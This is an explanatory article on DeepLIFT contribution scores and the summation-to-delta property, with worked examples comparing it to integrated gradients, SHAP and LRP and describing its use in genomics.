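# DeepLIFT contribution scores and the summation-to-delta property

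## Explaining one prediction by comparison with a reference input

DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures) is a method for explaining individual predictions of a neural network. The user supplies the input to be explained and a second input, the reference, which represents a neutral or default case. DeepLIFT runs the network on both and divides the difference between the two outputs among the input's features, so that each pixel or DNA letter receives one number, its contribution score. The scores must add up to the difference between the outputs, a requirement called summation-to-delta. Researchers at Stanford University developed the method in 2016 and 2017, largely for networks that analyze DNA sequences, and genomics laboratories still use it for that purpose.

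### How a network turns an input into a number

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each unit of a layer, or neuron, multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, sums the products and adds a constant, the bias. It then applies a nonlinearity, a function whose graph is not a straight line, to get its activation. Training sets the weights and biases, which stay fixed afterwards. The nonlinearities make predictions hard to explain. Without them, any stack of layers would be equivalent to one weighted sum, and a feature's contribution would simply be its weight times the amount by which it had changed.

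A small example network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and one hidden neuron with weights 1 and 2 and a bias of 2. When both inputs are −1, the neuron's weighted sum is −1 − 2 + 2 = −1. The neuron then applies a rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common nonlinearity that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so its activation is 0. The output layer multiplies this activation by 0.2 and adds 0.1, so the network's output is 0.1.

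Networks that sort inputs into classes usually end with a final nonlinearity that converts a score, called the logit, into a probability. For a yes-or-no question, this is the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−y)), where y is the logit. It turns a logit of 0 into 0.5 and a logit of 2 into about 0.88, and it flattens out as its output nears 1. For several classes, it is the softmax, which raises e to the power of each class's logit and divides each result by their total. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

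The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one input changes very slightly and the others stay fixed. In the small network with both inputs at 0, the hidden sum is 2, and the ReLU passes it on unchanged. Raising x₁ by 0.01 raises the output by 0.002, so the gradient with respect to x₁ is 0.2. By the same reasoning, the gradient with respect to x₂ is 0.4. With both inputs at −1, the hidden sum is negative and stays negative after a slight change to either input, so the ReLU still outputs zero and both gradients are 0. Software computes all the gradients of a network in a single backward pass, from the output to the inputs, by multiplying the rates of successive layers. DeepLIFT uses the same kind of backward pass with different numbers.

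### The attribution problem

Feature attribution estimates how much each feature of an input mattered to a model's prediction. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines the task formally: the model f takes an input x with d features and returns a single number f(x), and an attribution method returns d numbers, one per feature, that divide up the credit or blame for the prediction. These scores apply only to that prediction, so the same pixel may raise the score for "8" in one image and lower it in another. If a network has many outputs, the user must first pick one or combine several into a single number.

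The gradient gives one number per feature and takes little compute, but it measures how the output would respond to a small change in that feature. A feature can have contributed a great deal to a prediction that no longer responds to it. In the small network, both gradients are zero at x₁ = x₂ = −1, yet moving both inputs from 0 to −1 lowers the output from 0.5 to 0.1. In *Not Just A Black Box*, the preprint that introduced DeepLIFT, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) used a network with exactly these outputs and zero gradients to illustrate their argument that a ReLU at zero can still carry information, because it would have been active under other circumstances.

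Those "other circumstances" have to be specified. The drop of 0.4 is relative to the input (0, 0), and comparing the same prediction with a different input would give a different change to explain. The question "How much did this feature contribute?" therefore needs a reference input, just as "How far is it?" needs a starting point.

Changing the reference input can change each feature's share of the total as well as the total itself. Sarpong and Commey take the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), where the output is 1. With (0, 0) as the reference, both features have changed and neither could have raised the product alone, so it is reasonable to assign one half to each. With (1, 0) as the reference, only x₂ has changed, so it gets the full 1. The model and prediction are the same in both cases, but the two results do not conflict because each explains the change from a different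 reference.

The reference, called the baseline in many papers, is the input that the actual input is compared with. For images of handwritten digits, *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses an image of all zeros, which is the plain background with no digit. Other kinds of data need other references.

Their notation is compact. Let t be the activation of the output neuron on the actual input, and t⁰ its activation on the reference. The difference-from-reference, or delta, is Δt = t − t⁰. Every other neuron has a delta too, and so does every input feature: Δxᵢ = xᵢ − xᵢ⁰. The user chooses only the reference input. The reference activations of the hidden neurons follow from running that input through the network. For the small network, with (0, 0) as the reference, the values are these:

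| Quantity | On the reference | On the actual input | Difference-from-reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| x₂ | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Hidden neuron, weighted sum | 2 | −1 | −3 |
| Hidden neuron, after the ReLU | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Output t | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.4 |

The contribution score of feature i is the part of Δt that an attribution method assigns to Δxᵢ. It is written as C with subscripts Δxᵢ and Δt, or as Cᵢ when the output is clear. DeepLIFT gives C₁ ≈ −0.133 and C₂ ≈ −0.267, which are one third and two thirds of Δt = −0.4. The scores are in the units of the output, and a negative score means that the feature's change from its reference value lowered the output.

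DeepLIFT can be compared with four other attribution methods. Gradient × input multiplies each feature's value by the output's gradient with respect to that feature. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from the reference to the input and multiplies the average by the feature's change from its reference value. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output value itself and passes it back through the layers in proportion to each unit's weighted activation. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, averages a feature's marginal effect over all the orders in which features can switch from their reference values to their actual ones.

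### Origin in genomics and present use

The human genome contains millions of stretches of DNA, each a few hundred letters long, that help to switch genes on and off. They work through short sequences, called motifs, to which regulatory proteins bind. The protein GATA1, for instance, binds to motifs such as GATAA and GATTA. A neural network can learn to predict from the letters alone whether a stretch is active in a given type of cell. But biologists usually want the motifs more than the prediction, and they can't read the motifs directly from the network's weights. Attribution can help find them by giving each letter in a sequence a contribution score. A run of letters with high scores is a candidate motif.

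Biologists already had a more direct tool, *in silico* mutagenesis, which changes one letter at a time in the computer and records how the prediction changes. It is slow because every change needs its own run of the network. For an input of 2,114 letters, the input length of one current model, trying the three alternatives at each position takes 6,342 runs. It can also miss important motifs, as Shrikumar and colleagues stressed in 2017. If a sequence has two copies of a motif and one is enough for the full effect, destroying either copy leaves the prediction unchanged, so both look unimportant. DeepLIFT needs one backward pass after the network has run on the input and the reference. Because it measures change from a reference that contains neither copy, it can give credit to both.

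In their 2016 preprint, Avanti Shrikumar, Peyton Greenside, Anna Shcherbina and Anshul Kundaje tested the method on a simplified version of the motif problem. They generated sequences of 200 letters and trained a network to distinguish those containing both the pattern GATA and the pattern CAGATG from those containing only one. The network achieved an area under the ROC curve of 0.907, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. It must have learned both patterns, since neither alone is enough to classify a sequence. In the example they plotted, DeepLIFT gave large scores to both patterns, while gradient × input missed GATA. One sequence can't show how often this happens, but it does show that the choice of attribution method can determine whether a biologist sees a motif.

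A revised paper, *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, soon replaced the preprint, whose abstract now directs readers to it. The revised paper appeared in 2017 in the proceedings of the 34th International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). It kept the reference and the deltas and added an optional rule that treats positive and negative contributions separately. It also included a fuller genomic test, using random DNA with inserted motifs for GATA1 and a second protein, TAL1, so that it was known in advance which letters should score highly for each task.

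Much of DeepLIFT's current use in genomics is with ChromBPNet, a network that reads 2,114 letters of DNA and predicts how accessible the middle of that stretch is to proteins in a particular cell type. In *ChromBPNet*, Pampari, Shcherbina and colleagues (2025) score individual letters with DeepLIFT and its relative DeepSHAP, which combines scores of this kind with approximate Shapley values. The largest application so far may be *Multiomics and deep learning dissect regulatory syntax in human development*, an atlas published in *Nature*. Liu, Jessa and colleagues (2026) measured 817,740 fetal cells from 12 organs and kept 945 ChromBPNet models covering 189 cell types. They scored every letter of the input windows with DeepLIFT and clustered the high-scoring stretches into 508 motifs. They interpreted the 493 motifs with positive scores as promoting accessibility; the other 15 had negative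 scores.

Some of the atlas's results bear on the separate question of whether a cell really uses the letters that a network relies on. One stretch of DNA that is active in the precursors of red blood cells in the fetal liver contained two high-scoring GATA motifs, which fits what biologists already knew about GATA1's role in making red blood cells. Kundaje is an author of both the ChromBPNet paper and the atlas, so neither is a fully independent endorsement of the method.

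*Multimodal deep learning enhances genomic risk prediction for cardiometabolic diseases* uses DeepLIFT to rank the genetic variants in a model that predicts disease risk, partly because DeepLIFT needed much less memory than SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values. In computer vision, *MambaLIFT* (2026) applies the comparison with a reference to VMamba, a newer type of image network. Adoption has been slower in medicine. According to the review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), researchers have applied DeepLIFT to slides of colon cancer, but there is no standard way to use it in the clinic yet.

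## What summation-to-delta requires, and how a score becomes a share

### The equation and its scope

In the small example network, moving x₁ alone from 0 to −1 lowers the output by 0.2, and moving x₂ alone lowers it by 0.4. Moving both lowers it by 0.4, not by 0.6, because the ReLU cannot go below zero. The separate effects of the two features do not add up to their joint effect, so an attribution method needs some way of dividing the joint effect between them. Summation-to-delta fixes the total to be divided:

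C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ = Δt

Here t is the target neuron, and the scores C₁ to Cₙ divide up its change. The equation fixes only their sum, so −0.2 and −0.2 would satisfy it as well as DeepLIFT's −0.133 and −0.267.

In their 2017 paper, Shrikumar and colleagues allow scores to be assigned to any set of neurons, not just input features, that is "necessary and sufficient" to compute t. The neurons can come from one layer or several. A set is sufficient if its activations determine t. Otherwise part of the change could reach t through neurons outside the set, and the scores would miss it. Necessity excludes redundant neurons, which would make the same change count twice. In the small network, x₁ and x₂ are a valid set, and so is the hidden neuron by itself, with a score of −0.4. Putting all three in one set would give a total of −0.8, twice the actual change.

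The requirement therefore applies at every layer. If the early layers of a DNA network act as motif detectors, a biologist can score the detectors instead of the letters, and the total will be the same. The target can also be a hidden neuron. In the small network, the hidden neuron's activation changes by −2 from the reference to the actual input, and DeepLIFT assigns −0.67 of that change to x₁ and −1.33 to x₂.

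In the 2016 preprint, Shrikumar and colleagues use a slightly different condition. They require a "minimally sufficient" set, which is sufficient but contains no smaller set that is. This is more exact than "necessary and sufficient", because the hidden neuron in the small network is not strictly necessary. Anyone who knows x₁ and x₂ can compute the output without its activation. But minimality is too strict for DNA. A network usually receives each letter as four numbers, one each for A, C, G and T, with a 1 for the letter present and 0 for the others. Any three of these numbers determine the fourth, so the full input layer is never minimal, yet DeepLIFT's scores for all four still add up correctly. It is safer to define the set by the network's wiring, requiring every route from the input to t to pass through exactly one neuron in the set.

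### Dividing up an insurance premium

The equation is easiest to read in a linear model, where the separate effects do add up and there is nothing to argue about. Suppose an insurer sets the yearly premium for a car, in dollars, as

premium = 100 + 8a + 50b − 30c

where a is the distance driven per year in thousands of miles, b is the number of recent claims and c is the number of years as a customer. The reference is a driver with the values (10, 0, 2), who pays $120. An applicant with the values (20, 2, 4) has to pay $240 and wants to know where the extra $120 comes from.

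| Feature | Reference | Applicant | Change | Dollars per unit | Contribution score | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, a | 10 | 20 | +10 | 8 | 80 | 67% |
| Claims, b | 0 | 2 | +2 | 50 | 100 | 83% |
| Years as a customer, c | 2 | 4 | +2 | −30 | −60 | −50% |
| Total | | | | | 120 | 100% |

The scores are in dollars because the premium is in dollars. Scores for different features can therefore be compared even when the features have no common unit, as with miles and claims.

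A share can be negative, as it is for the years as a customer, or exceed 100%. If the applicant had been a customer for five years instead of four, the premium would be $210, and the claims would account for $100 of a $90 increase, or 111%. After eight years, the premium would be $120, the same as the reference driver's. The scores would then be 80, 100 and −180, and percentages would be meaningless because the total is zero. A prediction can therefore match the reference output even when the individual scores are large. When the total is small, the scores are more informative than the percentages.

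Scores can also be summed over groups of features. For example, distance and claims together added $180 to the premium. In the 2016 preprint, Shrikumar and colleagues added the scores of a pixel's red, green and blue values to get one score for the pixel. In their 2017 genomic test, they added the scores of all the letters in a motif. Each group's total is a share of the difference between the output and its reference value, and if each feature is in exactly one group, the totals add up to the whole difference.

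In *Integrated Gradient Correlation*, Lelièvre and Chen (2024) trained a network to predict the contrast of a photograph from brain scans of people looking at it. Each scan had nearly 20,000 measuring points for each half of the visual cortex. To compare whole brain areas, they required an area's score to be the sum of its points' scores. These scores describe the whole dataset instead of one prediction, and they add up to the correlation between predicted and true contrast. The total was strongly positive for the area called V1 and negative for its neighbors V2 and V3. Lelièvre and Chen think it more likely that V2 and V3 correct for overestimates elsewhere than that the network would do better without them.

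The constant 100 in the formula receives no score because it is part of both premiums and cancels in the difference. Shrikumar and colleagues prove this for any neuron that computes a weighted sum. Let y be the sum of wᵢxᵢ plus a bias b. On the reference, y⁰ is the sum of wᵢxᵢ⁰ plus the same b. Subtracting y⁰ from y cancels b, so Δy is the sum of wᵢΔxᵢ. In a network, a bias can still affect the scores of the features, because it helps determine where a nonlinearity bends. If the hidden neuron of the small network had a bias of 10 instead of 2, its weighted sum would fall from 10 to 7 and never reach the flat part of the ReLU. The output would then drop by 0.6 instead of 0.4, and this larger drop would be divided between x₁ and x₂.

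In the premium formula, the contribution score for claims equals the effect of removing them. If the applicant had made no claims, the premium would be exactly $100 lower. In a network with nonlinearities, a score is still a share of the joint change, but it need not equal the effect of undoing one input's change. In the small network, x₁ has a score of −0.133, but returning x₁ to 0 while x₂ stays at −1 leaves the output at 0.1.

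### Reasons for requiring the sum

A ranking may be enough for a user who only wants to see which pixels mattered most for the label "cat". The case for requiring scores to add up is stronger when people use the model's output as a number. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), who introduced integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call the same requirement completeness and describe it as a check that the accounting is reasonably comprehensive. They also use the example of insurance premiums, estimated from a person's credit record. If an explanation covers only $80 of a $120 increase, the applicant can fairly ask about the other $40.

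They also applied this kind of accounting to a network that predicted whether a molecule would be active against a given biological target, such as a protein. The input described each atom and each pair of atoms, and the reference set all these descriptions to zero. For one molecule, pairs of atoms joined by a bond contributed 46% of the prediction score, and all other pairs contributed −3%. By subtraction, the individual atoms contributed the remaining 57%. These percentages depend on completeness, which makes the contributions add up to a known total.

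Integrated gradients divides the difference between the model's outputs on the input and on the reference, so its attributions are approximately shares "of the prediction score" only if the reference output is close to zero. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend choosing such a reference where possible. In the premium example, the reference output is $120, so the claims account for $100 of the $120 difference between the applicant's premium and the reference driver's, not $100 of the applicant's full $240.

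Another argument is that completeness "grounds the meaning of the magnitude and sign" of attributions, as *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) puts it. Suppose a method returned 8, 10 and −6 for the applicant. The ranking and the proportions would be right, but nobody could tell from the scores how many dollars were at stake. Completeness rules out this and every other rescaling of the scores, as long as the total isn't zero. It also ties the sign of a score to a rise or fall in the output. But scores of 90, 90 and −60 also add up to 120, so completeness gives the scores a common scale without guaranteeing that each one is right.

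#### Sensitivity(a)

Completeness is also related to a more basic requirement, which Sundararajan and colleagues call Sensitivity(a). If the input differs from the reference in exactly one feature and the outputs differ too, that feature must receive a non-zero score. This requirement is hard to dispute because nothing else could have caused the difference.

The plain gradient fails the summation-to-delta test. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 after that. Between a reference of 0 and an input of 2, the output changes by 1. But the function is flat at 2, so the gradient there is 0, and so is any score that multiplies the gradient by the feature's value. A complete method has to give x a score of 1, because x is the only feature.

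Their proof for functions of several features starts from completeness, which makes the scores add up to the nonzero difference between the outputs. It concludes that, because only one feature has changed, that feature's score must equal the whole difference. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, noticed that this skips a step. The sum includes the unchanged features, and completeness alone doesn't stop a method from giving the credit to one of those. For example, if a driver differs from the reference only in having two claims and pays $100 more, a method could assign the $100 to distance, which has not changed, and nothing to claims. Its scores would satisfy completeness but violate Sensitivity(a).

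The proof works if unchanged features always score zero. Integrated gradients meets this condition because it multiplies each feature's change by an average gradient, and DeepLIFT does because it multiplies each change by a finite multiplier. Some other methods don't. If a method integrates the gradient along a winding path instead of a straight line, a feature that leaves its reference value and later returns to it might get a nonzero score. Sarpong and Commey repeat the shorter proof in their 2026 survey, although they list the missing condition separately as "missingness".

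Sensitivity(a) is a much weaker requirement than completeness. It applies only when a single feature has changed, and any non-zero score satisfies it, even one with the wrong sign. In most real comparisons, such as an image against a blank background, hundreds of features change, so Sensitivity(a) does not apply, but completeness still fixes the sum of the scores.

### Origins in cost sharing

Economists worked on the same kind of division long before deep networks existed. In a cost-sharing problem, several parties use a common facility whose cost depends on how much each of them demands, and that cost has to be divided among them. The requirement that the charges add up to the cost has a practical justification, since a lower total leaves a deficit and a higher one collects more than the facility costs.

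The obvious method is to charge everyone the marginal cost, which is the cost of one more unit at the current level of use. This often collects less or more than the total cost. Suppose two departments share a telephone exchange whose cost in dollars is the square of the total calls in thousands. One makes 1,000 calls and the other 3,000, so the exchange costs 4² = $16. The marginal cost is then $8 per thousand calls. Charging both departments that rate would collect $8 + $24 = $32, twice the total cost.

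A solution came from *Values of Non-Atomic Games* (1974), in which Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley studied games with so many players that no single one matters. As *Potential, consistency, and cost allocation prices* (2004) recounts, Billera, Heath and Raanan turned this theory into a method for setting prices. Their 1978 article was about internal telephone bills. The method increases all demands in proportion from zero to their actual levels and charges for each unit the average marginal cost along the way. In the example, the marginal cost rises steadily from $0 to $8 and averages $4, so the departments pay $4 and $12, for a total of $16.

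The Aumann–Shapley method becomes integrated gradients when features replace the demands, the network's output replaces the cost and the reference replaces zero demand. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge the correspondence, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn describe integrated gradients as taken from the Aumann–Shapley method, much as SHAP is taken from the Shapley value.

Some of the supporting theory carried over less well from cost sharing to attribution. In *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing*, Friedman (2004) proved directly that additive cost-sharing methods are sums of path methods. A method is additive if the charges for two separate costs add up to the charges for both together. A path method raises the demands from zero to their actual levels along a path and charges each party for the cost that arises as its own demand grows. Sundararajan and colleagues cited this theorem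 to support their claim that path methods are the only attribution methods that satisfy completeness and three other conditions.

Lundstrom and colleagues showed that the claim is false as stated. Friedman's theorem assumes that zero demand costs nothing, that extra demand never lowers the cost, that the cost function is smooth and that no one receives a negative charge. A neural network need not meet any of the conditions on the cost function, and a useful attribution method has to allow negative scores. Even the premium formula violates the second assumption, since each year as a customer lowers the price. Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the result by adding the condition that no feature may have a negative score if moving features from their reference values toward their actual ones can never lower the output. The dispute is about which methods are possible and does not affect the completeness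 of integrated gradients.

### Names for the same requirement

The idea has several names because it reached machine learning by several routes. Lelièvre and Chen note that completeness is called "efficiency" in work on sharing costs and gains. In game theory, efficiency means that the players' payoffs add up to what the whole group earns, where a group with no members earns nothing.

Lundberg and Lee call this property "local accuracy" in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced SHAP. They treat an explanation as a simple model whose output is a base value plus one number for each feature that is present. The explanation is locally accurate if, with all features present, it gives the same output as the original model. DeepLIFT fits this form when the base value is the output on the reference. SHAP uses the model's average prediction as the base value.

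The premium formula shows that the sum is a useful check on the algebra. For a linear model with independent features, SHAP assigns each feature its weight times its difference from the average. If the average driver has the values (10, 0, 2), the scores are again 80, 100 and −60, which sum to 120. Lundberg and Lee's formula for this case gives the constant b, here 100, as the base value. Adding the scores to that base value gives 220, but the premium is 240. The base value has to be the average premium, 120, which agrees with their general definition.

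| Name | Where it is usual | What the scores add up to |
|---|---|---|
| Summation-to-delta | DeepLIFT | The target neuron's difference-from-reference, at any layer |
| Completeness | Integrated gradients | The output on the input minus the output on the reference |
| Efficiency | Game theory and cost sharing | The value or cost of the whole group, with zero for an empty group |
| Local accuracy | SHAP | The output minus the base value |
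| Relevance conservation | Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | The output itself |

Relevance conservation differs from the other properties in that it divides t, not Δt. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced LRP in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* to divide a classifier's decision among the pixels of an image. *What is relevant in a text document?*, which applies the method to words, states that the relevances in each layer add up to the classifier's score for the class in question. Like summation-to-delta, this requirement holds throughout the network.

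Sarpong and Commey define LRP so that its scores add up to f(x), which equals f(x) minus the reference output only when the reference output is zero. They nevertheless write that LRP, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients all satisfy completeness and differ only in how they distribute the total. Lundberg and Lee describe LRP as DeepLIFT with every neuron's reference activation set to zero. A real reference input may not set every activation to zero, because a hidden neuron with a positive bias is active even when all its inputs are zero.

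Biases also complicate the sum of the contributions. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* introduces LRP through a linear model, in which each feature contributes its weight times its value. For the insurance applicant, the contributions are 160 for distance, 100 for claims and −120 for the years as a customer. They add up to 140, and reach the full premium of 240 only if the bias, a constant 100, counts as a contribution of its own or the method spreads it over the features.

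The two approaches differ most clearly for a driver identical to the reference. Summation-to-delta requires this driver's scores to sum to zero, and DeepLIFT scores every feature at zero because none differs from its reference value. Relevance conservation still distributes the whole $120: $80 to distance, $0 to claims, −$60 to the years as a customer and $100 to the constant.

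## How DeepLIFT computes scores that add up

DeepLIFT computes its scores in three passes through the network. The first runs the network on the reference and the second on the actual input, and the difference between a neuron's two activations is its delta. The third pass goes backwards from the output to the inputs and computes a multiplier for every neuron. A feature's contribution score is its multiplier times its delta.

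### Multipliers and their chain rule

A multiplier is a contribution per unit of change. For a neuron x and a target t,

m(x, t) = C / Δx

where C is x's contribution score for t. In the insurance formula, the multipliers are the dollars per unit: 8, 50 and −30. In the small network, x₁ changed by −1 and received a score of −0.133, so its multiplier is 0.133.

In their 2017 paper, Shrikumar and colleagues compare the multiplier to a partial derivative. Both measure change in the output per unit of change in an input, but the derivative uses an infinitely small change, while the multiplier uses the full change from the input's reference value to its actual value. So x₁ can have a multiplier of 0.133 at a point where its gradient is 0.

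The definition doesn't help anyone find a score, because it already contains one. DeepLIFT therefore has fixed rules for the multipliers of single operations, such as a weighted sum or a ReLU, and combines them with a chain rule. If xᵢ feeds the neurons y₁, y₂ and so on, and these feed t, then

m(xᵢ, t) = Σⱼ m(xᵢ, yⱼ) · m(yⱼ, t)

Σⱼ means a sum over all the neurons yⱼ, so every route from xᵢ to t adds one term. The backward pass starts at the target, whose multiplier for itself is 1. Computing each earlier neuron's multiplier then requires only the multipliers of the neurons it feeds directly, so one pass is enough to compute them all.

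In the 2016 preprint, Shrikumar and colleagues first state the chain rule in terms of contributions. Each neuron receives a share of the contribution of every neuron it feeds, in proportion to its part in that neuron's delta. This requires dividing by the delta, which causes trouble when the delta is close to zero. Suppose two inputs push a weighted sum by +1 and −1, so that its delta is 0, and it feeds the target with a weight of 3. The contribution formula divides by zero, but the multipliers are well defined and give the inputs scores of +3 and −3.

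A multiplier of 0 for the weighted sum would also give the correct total in this example, since +3 and −3 cancel. The 2017 paper rejects this shortcut for neurons with a delta of zero, because positive and negative changes that cancel there would receive no credit.

### Rules for single operations

#### The Linear rule

For a weighted sum, the multiplier of each input is its weight. The bias cancels, as in the insurance formula, so the inputs' contributions add up to Δy. The same rule covers convolutions, which apply one small set of weights, called a filter, at many positions of an image or a DNA sequence. If the filter covers a DNA letter at several of these positions, the letter's contribution includes a term from each.

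When the inputs obey a constraint, two neurons that always give the same activation can produce different scores. For example, a DNA letter is encoded as four numbers, of which exactly one is 1 and the rest are 0. Take a neuron that reads a single letter with weights of 5, 6, 5 and 4 for A, C, G and T and a bias of 0. A second neuron with weights of 0, 1, 0 and −1 and a bias of 5 gives the same activation for every letter. If the reference is all zeros, the letter C gets a score of 6 from the first neuron and 1 from the second. Both scores satisfy summation-to-delta, because the activation for C is 6 in both neurons, while the reference activation is 0 in the first and 5 in the second.

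The two neurons differ only on the all-zeros reference, which does not represent any letter. In the preprint, Shrikumar and colleagues recommend the second form, in which the weights for each position average zero. An all-zeros reference then gives the average activation over the four letters, and no position gets systematically higher scores just because its weights have a higher average. If the reference's four numbers also add up to 1, as the background frequencies of the letters do, the total for the position is the same in both forms.

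#### The Rescale rule

A ReLU or a sigmoid has only one input, so summation-to-delta leaves no choice about the total. The input must receive the whole change in the output:

m(x, y) = Δy / Δx

This is the Rescale rule. In the small network, the hidden neuron's weighted sum fell by 3 and its activation fell by 2, so the ReLU's multiplier is 2/3. The chain rule then gives x₁ a multiplier of 1 × 2/3 × 0.2 ≈ 0.133, where 1 and 0.2 are the weights on the path from x₁ to the output. It gives x₂ a multiplier of 2 × 2/3 × 0.2 ≈ 0.267. Both inputs changed by −1, so their scores are −0.133 and −0.267.

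The name Rescale fits because the rule multiplies each input's contribution to the neuron by the same factor. The inputs contributed −1 and −2 to the weighted sum, and two thirds of each passes through the ReLU. The alternative RevealCancel rule treats positive and negative contributions separately instead of scaling them all by one factor.

For a ReLU, the multiplier is always between 0 and 1. It is 1 if the weighted sum is positive for both the reference and the input, and 0 if it is negative for both. If the sum changes sign between them, the multiplier is the fraction of the change that lies above zero. For a sigmoid whose input rises from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0.5 to about 0.88, so the multiplier is about 0.19. The derivative falls from 0.25 to about 0.10 over the same range.

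The preprint states the rule for any number of inputs, although the rule was meant for functions such as ReLUs and sigmoids. The formula divides Δy by the sum of the inputs' deltas, on the assumption that Δy approaches zero whenever that sum does. This is true for one input but can fail for two. If the inputs of max(x₁, x₂) go from (0, 0) to (1, −1), their deltas cancel but the output rises by 1, so the formula divides by zero. The 2017 paper restricts the Rescale rule to nonlinearities with a single input.

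#### Very small changes

If a neuron's weighted sum is very close to its reference value, the Rescale rule divides one tiny number by another. As the difference shrinks, the ratio approaches the derivative at the reference, so Shrikumar and colleagues use the derivative when the two values are close. Captum, Meta's library of attribution methods for PyTorch, switches to the ordinary derivative when the difference is smaller than 10⁻¹⁰.

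The switch barely changes the total, because the neuron's whole contribution is its multiplier times a change of nearly zero. But it can change individual scores. Suppose two features push the input of a sigmoid by +0.5 and −0.4999999, starting from 0. The output should rise by about 0.000000025, but in 32-bit arithmetic neighboring numbers just above 0.5 are about 0.00000006 apart. The computer may therefore record no change, and the multiplier would be 0 instead of 0.25. If the sigmoid is the output, both features would then score 0 instead of about +0.125 and −0.125.

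Captum's default threshold is too low to catch this case. Its documentation suggests adjusting the threshold to the numerical precision of the model.

### Proof that the scores add up

Both rules divide the change in one operation completely among that operation's inputs. The chain rule extends this property to the whole network. For two layers, the assumptions are

Σᵢ m(xᵢ, yⱼ) · Δxᵢ = Δyⱼ for every hidden neuron yⱼ

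Σⱼ m(yⱼ, t) · Δyⱼ = Δt

The sum of the input features' scores is then

Σᵢ m(xᵢ, t) · Δxᵢ

= Σᵢ Σⱼ m(xᵢ, yⱼ) · m(yⱼ, t) · Δxᵢ

= Σⱼ m(yⱼ, t) · [Σᵢ m(xᵢ, yⱼ) · Δxᵢ]

= Σⱼ m(yⱼ, t) · Δyⱼ

= Δt

The second line applies the chain rule, and the third reorders the sum. The bracket equals Δyⱼ by the first assumption, and the last step follows from the second. For a deeper network, the argument repeats one layer at a time, with the result for the later layers replacing the second assumption.

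The proof also works for the many networks with connections that skip layers. It starts with a list that contains only the target, with a contribution of Δt. Each neuron on the list is replaced with its inputs once every neuron it feeds has been replaced. Each replacement divides the neuron's contribution among its inputs without changing the total. At the end, only the input features are left, and their scores add up to Δt.

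The proof requires every operation to assign its full delta to its inputs, but the operation can divide that delta among them in any way, so many different rules give the same total. The proof also gives the size of the error if one operation doesn't assign its full delta. If that operation leaves 0.5 unassigned and its multiplier for the output is 2, the scores miss the correct total by 1. Products and max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in a group, can cause such errors.

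Even a correct implementation has small rounding errors. *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations*, from the documentation of the genomics library tangermeme, notes that the difference between the two sides is usually close to zero instead of exactly zero.

### A worked example with two ReLUs

A network with two hidden neurons shows how the contributions of different routes combine. It has the inputs x₁ and x₂ and computes

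h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

y = 2h₁ − h₂ + 3

The input is (2, 1) and the reference is (0, 0). Let z₁ and z₂ be the weighted sums before the two ReLUs. The forward passes give these values:

| Quantity | On the reference | On the actual input | Difference-from-reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| z₁ = x₁ + x₂ − 1 | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| h₁ = ReLU(z₁) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
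| z₂ = x₁ − x₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h₂ = ReLU(z₂) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| y = 2h₁ − h₂ + 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

The scores must add up to 3.

The backward pass starts at y, where the Linear rule gives h₁ a multiplier of 2 and h₂ a multiplier of −1. At the first ReLU, z₁ rose by 3 and h₁ by 2, so the Rescale rule gives a multiplier of 2/3. At the second, z₂ and h₂ both rose by 1, so the multiplier is 1. The multiplier of z₁ for y is therefore 2/3 × 2 = 4/3, and that of z₂ is 1 × (−1) = −1.

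Each input feeds both weighted sums. The weights of x₁ are 1 and 1, and those of x₂ are 1 and −1, so

m(x₁, y) = 1 × 4/3 + 1 × (−1) = 1/3

m(x₂, y) = 1 × 4/3 + (−1) × (−1) = 7/3

Multiplying by the changes of 2 and 1 gives scores of 2/3 for x₁ and 7/3 for x₂, which add up to 3. The same scores appear when each path is worked out separately, as the feature's change times the multipliers along the path:

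| Feature | Path through h₁ | Path through h₂ | Contribution score |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2 × 1 × 2/3 × 2 = 8/3 | 2 × 1 × 1 × (−1) = −2 | 2/3 |
| x₂ | 1 × 1 × 2/3 × 2 = 4/3 | 1 × (−1) × 1 × (−1) = 1 | 7/3 |
| Total | 4 | −1 | 3 |

The bottom row contains the contributions of the hidden neurons: h₁ added 4 to the output and h₂ took away 1.

The paths also show why x₂ has the higher score although it changed only half as much as x₁. Raising x₁ increases both hidden neurons, whose effects on the output have opposite signs, so most of x₁'s contribution through h₁ cancels. Raising x₂ increases h₁ and holds h₂ down, and both effects raise the output. Gradient × input gives scores of 2 and 3 on this network, which add up to 5 instead of 3.

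#### When a ReLU starts exactly at zero

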